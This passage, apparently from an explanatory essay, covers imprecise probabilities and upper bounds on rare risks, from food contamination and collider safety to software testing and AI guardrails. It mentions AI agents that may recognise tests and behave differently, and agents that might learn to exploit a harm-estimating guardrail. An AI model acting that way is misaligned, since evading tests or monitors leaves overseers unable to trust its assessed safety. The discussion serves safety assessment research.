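| Strength 1 to 8 | 73–77% | 4–27% |

The wide range in the last cell covers both an assessor who largely trusts the prior and one who largely trusts the data. Walter and Coolen refine this approach with a more complicated set of parameters, boat-shaped when plotted, that gives extra precision when the prior and the data agree especially well.

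Conflict between the prior and the data also matters for the contamination class. Al-Labadi and Evans find that the inferences they study are robust to changes in the prior when it fits the data, but may not be when it doesn't. They take this as a reason to check for conflict before reporting any result.

### The priors behind the aluminium result

The assessment of aluminium in chocolate from the previous section was a robust Bayesian analysis. For each of the seven product groups, Raices Cruz and colleagues model whether a child eats the product in a given week, how much the child eats and how much aluminium the product contains. They use lognormal distributions for the amounts and concentrations, and a beta prior for the chance of eating the product. They then update the priors with survey data on consumption and laboratory measurements of aluminium. Their estimate of the change in consumption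 since the survey relies only on expert judgement.

The priors for the amounts and concentrations each have a centre g, on a logarithmic scale, and a strength of 5. After n measurements with an average of m, the centre becomes (5g + nm)/(5 + n), the same kind of weighted average as in the beta model. In the standard analysis, g is 3.5 for the concentrations and −3 for the amounts. In the robust analysis, g can be anywhere from 1 to 6 for the concentrations and from −5 to 1 for the amounts. Because the scale is logarithmic, the highest prior guess at a typical concentration is about 150 times the lowest, and for the amounts the factor is about 400.

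Finding the bounds means optimising over the two prior centres and the experts' 25th percentile for the change in consumption. The Nelder–Mead search algorithm tries successive combinations of these three numbers, simulates the children's intake for each, and searches for the combination with the highest share of children above the tolerable intake. Random error in the simulations tends to push the reported maximum up, because the algorithm tends to select combinations whose simulated share was high by chance. The algorithm can also miss the true maximum, which would make the reported bound too low.

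With these illustrative ranges, the upper bound at 98% certainty rises from 0.05% to 1.2% of children. The 1.2% comes from using the highest prior centre for both the concentrations and the amounts. The prior centre matters less when there are more measurements. Raising g from 3.5 to 6 multiplies the typical concentration by 2.3 with 10 measurements, but by only 1.13 with 100. In this model, a prior centre far from the data also raises the estimated variation in concentrations, which puts more children in the upper tail and so increases the estimated number who exceed the limit.

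### Why a vacuous range never narrows

An assessor who wants to assume nothing might include every possible prior, but the resulting range would stay at 0–100% whatever the evidence. Suppose the evidence is 1,000 times more probable if a hypothesis is false than if it is true. A prior of 99% falls to 9%, but a prior of 99.999% falls only to 99%. However strong the evidence, the set contains priors high enough to remain close to 100%. Gong and Meng prove that the generalised Bayes rule can never narrow a vacuous (0–100%) range if every distribution in the set gives the evidence a probability above some positive minimum. Philosophers call the problem *belief inertia*.

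An upper bound on a posterior probability therefore depends on an upper bound on the prior. To conclude "at most 5%" from evidence that favours the alternative hypothesis by 100 to 1, an assessor must be able to defend an upper bound of 84% on the prior. If the evidence favours the alternative by only 10 to 1, the prior can be at most 34%.

The beta model's range for the next trial can start at 0–100% and shrink to 0–2% after 100 trials without an event because the assessor has fixed s at 2, which excludes priors that express a firm opinion. A vacuous set would include a prior that puts all its probability on a rate of 50%, and no run of trials without events would change that prior. If the assessor allowed s to be any size, the upper limit after the 100 trials, s/(s + 100), could be arbitrarily close to 100%.

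Walley accepted this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought vacuous models were too trivial to be of much practical use and recommended near-vacuous priors instead. The philosopher Susanna Rinard goes further and argues that a vacuous prior is never a legitimate state of belief. Another proposal is to change the updating rule so that it drops any prior under which the observed data were extremely improbable. The prior that puts all its probability on a 50% rate would then be dropped after 100 trials without an event. But somebody would have to choose the threshold for "extremely improbable", and the encyclopedia notes that nobody has yet worked out the details.

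### Dilation

Updating can also turn a precise probability into a vacuous one. In an example from the statistician Andrew Gelman that Gong and Meng analyse, a boxer is to fight a wrestler, nobody has any idea who will win, and somebody tosses a fair coin. A witness to both events reports only that either the coin landed heads and the boxer won, or it landed tails and the boxer lost. The probability of heads was 1/2 before the report, but updating on the report widens it to the whole range from 0 to 1.

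Suppose the fight and the toss are independent, and the boxer wins with probability q. Heads and a win occur together with probability q/2, and tails and a loss with probability (1 − q)/2, so the probability of heads given a match is q. If the witness had reported a mismatch, the probability of heads would be 1 − q.

| Boxer's chance of winning | Heads, given a match | Heads, given a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
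| 10% | 10% | 90% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 90% | 10% |

Since q can be anything from 0 to 1, the probability of heads goes from exactly 50% to a range of 0–100% whichever report the witness gives. This is an example of *dilation*, in which the range for an event widens whatever the evidence turns out to be. The contamination test at the start of this section didn't cause dilation, because the range widened after a positive result but narrowed after a negative one.

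Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman proved in 1993 that dilation can happen only if the set contains at least one distribution under which the event and the evidence are independent. In the example, this is the distribution with q = 50%, under which a match doesn't change the probability of heads. A match is evidence for heads under the distributions on one side of it and for tails under those on the other. The panel testing food can't encounter dilation because a positive test is evidence of contamination under all of its priors.

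Suppose the panel knows from long records that the chance of contamination is exactly 5%, and a factory installs a warning light that nobody has tested. If the light could be anything from a perfect detector to one that works backwards, the panel's 5% becomes 0–100% whether the light is on or off. But if the panel can judge only that contamination doesn't make the light *less* likely to come on, the chance of contamination is at most 5% when the light is off and at least 5% when it is on.

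### Is dilation a reason to reject sets of priors?

The philosopher Roger White describes a puzzle about sets of priors. Someone who knows whether a boxer won a fight writes the true answer on the heads side of a fair coin and the false answer on the tails side, then paints over the markings that show which side is heads. The coin is tossed and lands with "the boxer won" facing up. You know nothing about the fight, so this seems to tell you nothing about whether the coin landed heads. But if your opinion is a set of priors, your probability of heads goes from 50% to 0–100%. *Is Imprecise Credence Rational?* (2008), a blog post about a talk by White, presents the puzzle as an argument for the old-fashioned view that someone with no idea whether a claim is true should give it a probability of 50%.

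White also appeals to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, which requires people's present opinions to match the opinions they expect to hold later. You know before the toss that your probability will become 0–100% whichever side faces up, so by this principle it should be 0–100% already. But the coin is fair, so 50% is plainly right.

One reply is that the visible side is relevant to the toss. It would be irrelevant only if the boxer's chance of winning were exactly 50%, and someone ignorant about the fight hasn't accepted that figure. The philosophers Casey Hart and Michael Titelbaum add that the result is surprising even with precise probabilities. Someone who is 90% sure that the boxer won must become 90% sure of heads on seeing "the boxer won", although the coin is fair and the fight had no effect on it. On this view, the confusion comes from learning that two unrelated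 things are either both true or both false, rather than from imprecision.

The philosopher James Joyce answers the argument from Reflection by looking at the whole set of distributions instead of its range. The range is 0–100% in both cases, but the individual distributions differ. The distribution that gives heads 90% after one side gives it 10% after the other, and the average is 50%, as the table shows. Every distribution in the set therefore obeys the Reflection Principle. Topey disagrees in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle*, arguing that Joyce's account leads to inconsistent beliefs when combined with the principle. He concludes that defenders of the account must either find a compelling reason to reject Reflection or accept a precise probability in White's case.

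Gong and Meng think the answer depends on what the range means. If it is an estimate of some true probability, a procedure that is certain to make it worse is a poor one. If its ends are buying and selling prices, dilation only means that the person stops trading, and they lose nothing they were committed to. EFSA treats a range as a prediction of where the assessors' own judgement would settle. The widening is easier to accept on that reading, because the report of a match makes the probability of heads depend on a question about the fight that the assessors haven't answered.

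Other updating rules can avoid dilation in such cases, but they have worse faults. *Dempster's rule*, from the theory of belief functions, leaves the coin at 50%. It also moves the boxer's chance from 0–100% to exactly 50% after either report, a precision that neither report seems to justify. It does worse in a puzzle about three prisoners, one of whom will receive parole by a fair draw. Prisoner A asks the guard to name one of the other two who won't be released. Under Dempster's rule, A's chance rises from 1/3 to 1/2 whichever name the guard gives. Someone who followed the rule could sell a bet paying €1 if A is released for €0.34 before the guard spoke and buy it back for €0.49 afterwards, losing €0.15 for certain. The generalised Bayes rule widens A's chance from 1/3 to a range of 0–1/2, which is dilation but not a sure loss.

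However, Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) point out in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* that dilation conflicts with a Bayesian result, due to Frank Ramsey and I. J. Good, that free information is worth having before a decision. Before the witness speaks, a person would pay €0.45 for a bet that returns €1 on heads. After either report, they are no longer committed to paying anything for it. If they would then turn the bet down, they do better by not listening to the witness.

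Bayesians often answer worries about priors by showing that different priors lead to increasingly similar conclusions as data accumulate. In *Distention for Sets of Probabilities*, Stewart and Nielsen repeat a point made by Seidenfeld and his co-authors, that the short run often matters more. In the example, the fight happens only once, so no later data will bring the range for the coin back to 50% unless somebody reveals the winner or how the coin landed.

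## What evidence can support a low upper bound

Evidence for a low upper bound is often evidence that something hasn't happened. In 1999 physicists used such evidence to argue that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a new particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, wouldn't destroy the Earth. RHIC was about to smash gold nuclei together, and some people feared that the collisions might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that would fuse with ordinary nuclei and keep growing until it had consumed the planet.

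### Bounding a risk without estimating it

The Moon has survived 4.5 billion years of cosmic-ray collisions similar to those at RHIC. Busza and colleagues used this to calculate upper bounds on the probability that RHIC would cause a catastrophe during its planned ten years of operation. Dar and colleagues calculated their bounds from the observed rate of supernovae, because strangelets formed in space would end up inside stars and destroy them. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, examined both sets of bounds. The last column of the table multiplies each bound by a world population of 6 billion.

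| Evidence | Upper bound for ten years | Expected deaths at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Moon, least cautious assumptions | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
| Moon, more cautious | 2 in a million | 12,000 |
| Moon, most cautious | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Supernovae, rapid destruction | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
| Supernovae, destruction within a billion years | 2 in a million | 12,000 |

As Kent stresses, these figures show only that a higher risk would probably have had effects that nobody has seen. They don't estimate the risk itself. A risk of exactly zero, which current physics predicts, fits all five rows. By contrast, the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly gave an estimate when he said that calculations had put the chance of the first atomic bombs destroying the world at slightly under three in a million. Kent found nothing in the calculations to support that estimate.

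A bound can still be too high to reassure anyone. Kent proposes asking whether we would go ahead if we knew the risk was equal to the bound. Multiplying a bound of 2 in 100 million by the world's population gives 120 expected deaths, and he doubts that any government would approve a physics experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. The head of the panel at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, called this multiplication "absurd". But anyone who thinks one disaster killing billions is at least as bad as the same number of separate deaths has to take the expected death toll seriously.

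Dar and colleagues also wrote that RHIC would be safe to run for 500 million years. Their bound of 2 in 100 million per decade, multiplied by the 50 million decades in that period, comes to 1, so the bound allows the Earth's destruction to be very likely over that time.

Kent took his standard for "low enough" from British policy on radioactive waste, which didn't accept more than a one-in-a-million annual risk of killing about five people. Destroying the Earth would kill 6 billion people, so allowing the same number of expected deaths gives a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ per year. Even the lowest bound in the table is 2,000 times higher. Counting future generations would make the limit ten million times stricter. One objection is that this ignores the benefits of research. Another is that asteroids already impose an extinction risk of perhaps 10⁻⁹ per year, so a smaller added risk hardly matters.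 Kent partly accepts the first objection, but replies to the second that natural dangers don't normally entitle anyone to impose avoidable ones. After his criticism, Busza and colleagues withdrew their claim that the bounds alone were reassuring and relied instead on theoretical arguments that strangelets of this kind don't exist.

In a note added in 2015, Kent identified another weakness in the lunar bounds. They are set at the level of risk at which cosmic rays would have produced, on average, one destructive strangelet on the Moon. At that level, the Moon would still have had a 37% chance of surviving, so its survival is weak evidence against a risk of that size. If we rule out only those risks that would have given the Moon less than a 5% chance of surviving, every lunar bound becomes three times as high.

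### Zero failures in n trials

The same factor of three appears whenever a test produces no failures. If a system fails with probability p on each of n independent trials, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p.

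| Claim about the failure rate | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| At most 5% | 59 |
| At most 1% | 299 |
| At most 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| At most 1 in a million | about 3 million |

Three million trials take almost six years at one a minute, day and night, and a single failure raises the number of trials needed to about 4.7 million. Supporting a bound of one fatal crash per 100 million miles takes about 300 million miles without a fatal crash. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) recounts how the RAND Corporation used classical statistics in this way to work out how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive.

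The 95% is a confidence level, not the probability that the system meets the bound. The bound applies to each use separately, so the chance of at least one failure grows with the number of uses. A system with a one-in-a-million chance of failure per use has a 63% chance of failing at least once in its first million uses. After n trials without a failure, the upper limit on p is the value that gives n failure-free uses a 5% chance. The upper limit on the chance of at least one failure in the next n uses is therefore 95%. Lowering that limit to 5% takes about 58 times as many failure-free trials as there will be uses.

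### When trials differ from use

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and that each one resembles real use. If 1,000 tests consist of 50 batches, and all the tests in a batch pass or fail together, then there are only 50 independent trials and the bound is about 6% instead of 0.3%.

A change in the mix of cases between testing and use can also raise the bound. If no type of case is more than r times as common in use as in testing, and each type keeps its own failure rate, then the overall failure rate in use is at most r times the rate in testing. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives a driving example in which adverse scenarios make up 14% of one operating context and 9% of another. A bound established in the harder context rises by only 6% when applied to the easier one. In the other direction, r is 14/9 and the bound rises by 56%.

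Untested types of case can raise the upper bound considerably. After three million tests without a failure, the upper bound is one in a million for cases like those tested. But if one use in 1,000 is of an untested type, the overall upper bound is about one in 1,000, because all of those uses might fail.

AI systems create a further difficulty because they may recognise a test and behave differently in it. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies what an AI agent's logs can establish about its risk after a change, such as a stricter safety gate. The analysis assumes that everything the change leaves in place works as before, and that the agent doesn't alter its behaviour because it has learned about the change. One experiment included two gates that refuse a risky action and let the agent try again. A log of 7,200 episodes couldn't settle whether either gate was acceptable, because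 the original system never refused anything and the log therefore didn't show how the agent behaved after a refusal. Rerunning only the blocked episodes from saved states settled both cases with half as many agent calls as a live test would have needed. For a gate that instead stops the agent, the upper bound was up to 2.5 times higher when the log didn't show at which step harm occurred.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

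Assessors usually know something about a system besides its test record, such as how its developers built it. Conservative Bayesian inference lets them use this knowledge without specifying a complete prior. They state only the beliefs they can defend, then report the worst result from all priors that fit those beliefs. One example of such a belief, from *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018), is 90% confidence that the probability of a catastrophic failure is below 0.001.

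Suppose assessors are 90% confident that a system fails at most once in 10,000 uses, and they want to show that it fails at most once in 1,000. The worst prior puts the 90% at exactly 1 in 10,000, the highest rate it allows, and the other 10% just above 1 in 1,000, where a clean record counts against it least. After n tests without failure, their confidence in the 1-in-1,000 claim is at least

0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ / (0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.999ⁿ).

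This confidence reaches 95% after 830 successful tests, compared with 2,995 for the classical bound. But confidence in the original 1-in-10,000 claim stays at 90% however many tests succeed. The worst prior for that claim puts the remaining 10% of the probability just above 1 in 10,000, where tests cannot distinguish it from the other 90%.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, measure how many more failure-free uses an assessor needs without a complete prior. Under a uniform prior, 4,602 failure-free uses give a 99% probability that the next 46 will also succeed. An assessor who accepts only the probabilities that this prior assigns to three ranges of failure rates needs roughly 39,000 to 47,000 failure-free uses to reach the same 99%, depending on the ranges' boundaries.

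The method gives much stronger results if a program might contain no faults. For example, assessors might give that a probability of 90% and assume nothing about the failure rate if the program does have faults. If it has run without failure for as many uses as it will have in future, the chance of any failure in those future uses is at most 2.6%. This bound comes from Salako and Muhammad's formula for this case, and the classical limit was 95%. The assessors need a prior probability of about 82% that the program has no faults to conclude "at most 5%". A single failure in testing returns the upper bound to 100%, because it shows that the program has faults and the assessors have assumed nothing about the failure rate in that case.

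Few people would give a large neural network an 82% chance of being faultless. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) concludes that road testing must be combined with very strong prior beliefs, which are harder to support for machine learning than for conventional software. It recommends adding a separate safety system that engineers can verify by conventional methods. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes another approach, "confidence bootstrapping", in which developers start with limited deployment and use its record of safe operation to justify each wider stage.

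Prior beliefs also limit how much evidence from an old context can raise confidence in a new one. In the driving example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, 200 failure-free scenarios in the new context give a confidence of 84.4%. Adding 1,000 from the old context raises it to 89.9%, where it levels off. Assessors can also treat the independence of tests as uncertain, and *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) derives the lowest confidence consistent with their doubts.

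### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

All these bounds hold only if the reasoning behind them is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, ask what to believe when a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the report's argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A).

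The report gives only P(X|A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. If the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in 1,000 chance of happening if it is, the overall probability P(X) is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

That answer depends on a guess about P(X|not A). If assessors know nothing about it, it can be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the upper bound is

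0.999 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.001 × 1 ≈ 0.1%.

The assessors could not justify an upper bound below 0.1% even if the report had called the catastrophe impossible. The lower bound is still about one in a billion. To lower the upper bound, they must either reduce the chance of a flaw or find a separate reason to think the catastrophe is unlikely even if the argument fails.

| Chance of a flaw | Chance of catastrophe if flawed | Upper bound on catastrophe |
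|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Unknown | 0.1% |
| 0.01% | Unknown | 0.01% |
| 0.1% | At most 1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.1% | At most 0.1% | 1 in a million |

A flaw rate of 0.1% may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model suggesting that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. In a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors. Mistakes can also lie in the model or the underlying theory. In the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because its designers had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium.

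The RHIC argument also had a flaw, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is poor evidence that such disasters are rare. Their corrected analysis gave a bound of 10⁻¹² per year, which was still very low, but by then the collider had been running for five years. The supernova calculation had about 30 steps, and Ord and colleagues note that even a 1-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give about a 0.3% chance of at least one error.

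Doubt about an argument could lower a probability near 50% as easily as raise it, but when the stated figure is one in a billion, almost any alternative is higher. One objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so. How much a mistake in an argument matters also depends on what else we know. If an argument for the pencil's safety contained a mistake, we would still have our other reasons for thinking pencils harmless, but for a new technology, the argument may be almost all we have.

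A second safety argument can lower the upper bound on a risk. For CERN's Large Hadron Collider, physicists argued that any black holes it made would evaporate. They also argued that if such black holes were stable, those made by cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see. If two arguments each have a 0.1% chance of being flawed and their flaws are independent, the chance that both fail is one in a million. If their dependence is unknown, the Fréchet upper bound on that chance is still 0.1%. Kent warned that the arguments might not be independent in the RHIC case, because the calculations from the Moon and supernovae relied on some of the same physics as the theoretical arguments.

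### A cautious choice among hypotheses

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, try to bound the probability that an AI system's next action will cause harm. Their proposed guardrail would calculate this bound before each action and block the action if the bound is too high. They compare the problem to consulting a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory of the world. Averaging the members' predictions could hide a correct warning from a minority. The highest prediction is always at least as high as the correct one, but relying on it could let a single foolish member block everything. They therefore take the highest prediction among the theories that remain plausible given the data.

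In this made-up example, four theories predict the harm from one action:

| Theory | Probability given the data | Predicted chance of harm | Share of running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 0.1% | 70/70 = 100% |
| 2 | 20% | 2% | 20/90 = 22% |
| 3 | 9% | 10% | 9/99 = 9% |
| 4 | 1% | 60% | 1/100 = 1% |

The theories' average prediction, weighted by their probabilities, is 2%. The guardrail keeps each theory whose share of the running total is at least a cutoff α, and takes the highest prediction among them as its bound. This bound is 10% when α is 1.5% and 60% when α is 0.5%.

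The theorem guarantees that if α is below δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is never dropped and the true chance of harm never exceeds the bound. If the true theory has a prior probability of 20%, α must be below 2% for 90% reliability, which permits the 10% bound. For 95% reliability, α must be below 1%, and the bound returns to 60%. The guarantee doesn't cover the remaining cases. If a guardrail with 90% reliability allows an action whenever the bound is at most 10%, the average chance of harm could be as high as 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 100% = 19%.

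The main assumptions are that the list of theories is finite or countable and that it includes the true theory, which has a positive prior probability. Choosing α also requires knowing a lower limit on that prior probability. A separate theorem, for independent data from a fixed source, avoids α by choosing the theory with the highest product of probability and predicted harm. This theorem shows that the bound will hold once there is enough data, but not how much is enough. In both cases, if the list omits the true theory, the argument is flawed in the sense of Ord and colleagues.

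Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails in a simulated game. An agent chooses among ten actions, learns from the rewards, and "dies" if a reward exceeds a threshold, so the pursuit of reward conflicts with safety. Over 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps, a low α made the guardrail reject almost every action, which prevented most deaths but left the agent with little reward. With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely intervened and deaths were frequent. At intermediate values, the guardrail performed much like the simple average, and sometimes led to both more deaths and less reward than the average did.

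They also checked how often the bound was at least as high as the true chance of harm. For larger values of α, this happened much more often than the theorem guaranteed. But for actions with a 50% chance of harm, the bound was usually too low when α was large. The good overall record came from less dangerous actions, where an underestimate would have mattered less.

The paper lists six open problems:

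- limiting how many harmless actions the guardrail blocks
- estimating the probabilities of the theories efficiently
- finding the cautious theory quickly enough to use before each action
- working with partial theories, since a complete theory of the world is too large
- turning a description of harm in ordinary language into something with a probability
- correcting for errors in the neural network that estimates the bound, which an agent might learn to exploit

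### What later work has added

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, make the guardrail part of a larger plan for a "Scientist AI", a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. It would estimate the probability that another AI's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if that probability was too high. Their argument for this design contains no equations, so it doesn't tighten the 2024 bound.

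Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, prove a bound on a different quantity: the probability that training such a system produces a dangerous predictor. They call a predictor dangerous if using it behind a guardrail would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount, compared with giving no predictions. The theorem is

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

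R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when randomly initialised predictors are grouped by how well they score on the training objective. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the bound, R × C, would be one in a million.

The proof is short, but showing that C and R are small is difficult. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that C is small because training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its predictions. They concede that nobody can compute either number in practice. They illustrate the scale with a hypothetical mental-health chatbot that can cause mass harm only if its guardrail makes 10,000 separate mistakes. If 1% of predictors make any given mistake and the mistakes are independent, the share that make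 all of them is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and without that assumption the Fréchet bound is 1%, because the same predictors might make every mistake.

The theorem also measures danger by what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the training data. If the data don't reveal a hazard, a predictor that overlooks it can still count as safe. Bengio and colleagues exclude misuse and honest mistakes due to lack of data, and they leave testing their assumptions on a real system to future work.

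They suggest searching for dangerous predictors among those with similar training scores. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would be only weak evidence for it unless the search was enormous. Even with random sampling and a perfect test for danger, by the 3/n rule, showing that R is at most one in a billion would take about three billion predictors from each group, all of them safe.

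## Making decisions with bounds

Once assessors have stated a bound, decision-makers can sometimes use it to choose what to do about the risk without a point probability.

Suppose a regulator can spend €10 million on a precaution that would fully prevent a catastrophe costing €100 million. If the catastrophe has probability p without the precaution, doing nothing has an expected loss of €100p million, so the precaution is worth its price when p is above 10%. In general, a precaution that costs C and prevents a loss of L breaks even at p = C/L. If the regulator is told that p is at most 5%, the expected loss from doing nothing is at most €5 million, so the regulator can turn the precaution down without knowing whether p is 2% or 4%. If the regulator is told that p is at least 15%, the regulator can pay for the precaution. In both cases, every probability in the range leads to the same decision.

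A range of 1% to 30% doesn't settle the decision, because doing nothing is better at 1% and the precaution is better at 30%. The break-even probability still shows what further evidence would be useful. Lowering the upper limit to 15% wouldn't settle the decision, but lowering it to 9% would, because the whole range would then be below break-even. If the precaution cost less than €1 million, it would be the better choice throughout the original range.

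A decision-maker can either pick a number from the range or use a decision rule that works with the whole range. The philosopher John Broome recommends picking a number, even for climate policy: "Stick with expected value theory, since it is very well founded". But a regulator who does this will buy the precaution if they pick 12% and do nothing if they pick 8%, although the evidence favours neither figure.

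### Six rules on one table

Suppose the regulator also has a partial measure, which costs 6.5 and reduces the cost of the catastrophe from 100 to 40. Its expected loss is 6.5 + 40p.

| Probability p | Do nothing | Partial measure | Full precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 5% | 5 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 10% | 10 | 10.5 | 10 |
| 15% | 15 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 30% | 30 | 18.5 | 10 |

Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares five rules for such cases. A sixth, the Hurwicz mixture, is a compromise between two of them. Restated for losses, they are:

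- **Maximin expected utility** (the worst-case rule): choose the option whose highest expected loss is smallest.
- **Maximax** (the best-case rule): choose the option whose lowest expected loss is smallest.
- **Hurwicz mixture**: choose a weight α between 0 and 1 for pessimism, then choose the option with the smallest value of α × (highest expected loss) + (1 − α) × (lowest expected loss).
- **Interval dominance**: reject an option if even its lowest expected loss is greater than another option's highest.
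- **Maximality**: reject an option if some single alternative has a lower expected loss at every probability in the range.
- **E-admissibility**: keep an option only if, for at least one probability in the range, no alternative has a lower expected loss.

With a range of 1% to 30%, they give these results:

| Rule | Permitted options |
|---|---|
| Maximin | Full precaution |
| Maximax | Do nothing |
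| Hurwicz | Do nothing if α is below 31%, full precaution if it is above |
| Interval dominance | All three |
| Maximality | All three |
| E-admissibility | Do nothing, full precaution |

In this table, no option's loss falls as p rises, so the worst-case rule gives the same choice as assuming a probability of 30%. Knowing only that the probability is "at most 30%" would also lead to that choice, because the lower limit doesn't affect it. The best-case rule gives the same choice as assuming a probability of 1%.

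The worst-case rule can select an option that isn't the best at any single probability in the range. In Troffaes's example, a coin has a 28–70% probability of landing heads. One bet pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails, a second pays 0 on heads and 4 on tails, and a third pays 2.35 either way. The worst-case rule selects the third bet, although at every probability in the range one of the other two has a higher expected payoff. Choosing randomly between the first two bets, with an 80% chance of taking the first and a 20% chance of taking the second, gives an expected payoff of 2.40 whichever way the coin lands.

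Interval dominance is easy to compute but rejects few options. Suppose a token measure costs 5 and reduces the cost of the catastrophe from 100 to 90. Its expected loss is 5 + 90p, which ranges from 5.9 to 32. Interval dominance keeps it because 5.9 is below the 10 for full precaution. Maximality rejects it because doing nothing is better by 5 − 10p, which is at least 2 throughout the range. The results differ because interval dominance compares one option at its best probability with another at its worst, although both options face the same probability. Interval dominance is still useful as a quick first filter, since 100 options require 200 calculations of an upper or lower expected value, compared with 9,900 for maximality.

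### Why the partial measure is maximal but never best

The partial measure has a lower expected loss than full precaution when p is below 8.75%, and a lower one than doing nothing when p is above 10.8%. Neither alternative is better throughout the range, so the partial measure is maximal. But doing nothing is the best of the three options when p is below 10%, and full precaution is the best when p is above 10%. At 10%, both have an expected loss of 10, while the partial measure's is 10.5. The partial measure isn't best at any probability, so it isn't E-admissible.

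A random choice also beats it. If the regulator took full precaution with a probability of 60% and otherwise did nothing, the expected loss would be

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 100p = 6 + 40p,

which is 0.5 lower than the partial measure's at every p. Few governments would toss a coin over a catastrophe. But if the same risk exists at many sites, fully protecting 60% of them and leaving the rest alone gives the same average. Troffaes notes that maximality and E-admissibility agree when such mixtures are available, and also when there are only two options.

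The partial measure has some merit as a hedge if mixtures are impossible. Its expected loss is at most 8.5 above that of the best option, compared with 9 for full precaution and 20 for doing nothing. Oddly, whether an option is E-admissible can also depend on which other options are available. The regulator may choose the partial measure when the only alternative is doing nothing, or when the only alternative is full precaution, but not when both are available. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, counts this against E-admissibility. Here the dependence seems reasonable, because when both alternatives are available, one of them is always better than the partial measure, even though the regulator doesn't know which.

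Any option that is best under the best-case rule is E-admissible, any E-admissible option is maximal, and any maximal option survives interval dominance. The worst-case choice is always maximal but, as the coin shows, may not be E-admissible. Under interval dominance, maximality and E-admissibility, narrowing the range can remove permitted options but never add them. For example, if new evidence raised the lower limit from 1% to 9%, full precaution would beat the partial measure throughout the range, and maximality would permit only doing nothing and full precaution. The worst-case and best-case rules usually select a single option even when the range is 0–100%, which is convenient but hides how little the evidence constrains the probability.

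### Ellsberg's urn

Why would a reasonable person follow the worst-case rule instead of settling on a probability? The best-known argument comes from Daniel Ellsberg, who in 1961 described an urn with 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out four bets on a single draw:

| Bet | Wins on | Probability of winning |
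|---|---|---|
| I | Red | 1/3 |
| II | Blue | 0 to 2/3 |
| III | Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 |
| IV | Blue or yellow | 2/3 |

Many people prefer bet I, which wins on red, to bet II, which wins on blue, but prefer bet IV, which wins on blue or yellow, to bet III, which wins on red or yellow. No point probabilities can justify both preferences, because the first requires red to be more probable than blue and the second requires the reverse. The worst-case rule recommends both choices, because the lowest probability of winning is 1/3 for I and 0 for II, and 2/3 for IV and 1/3 for III. Maximality and E-admissibility permit each choice without requiring it.

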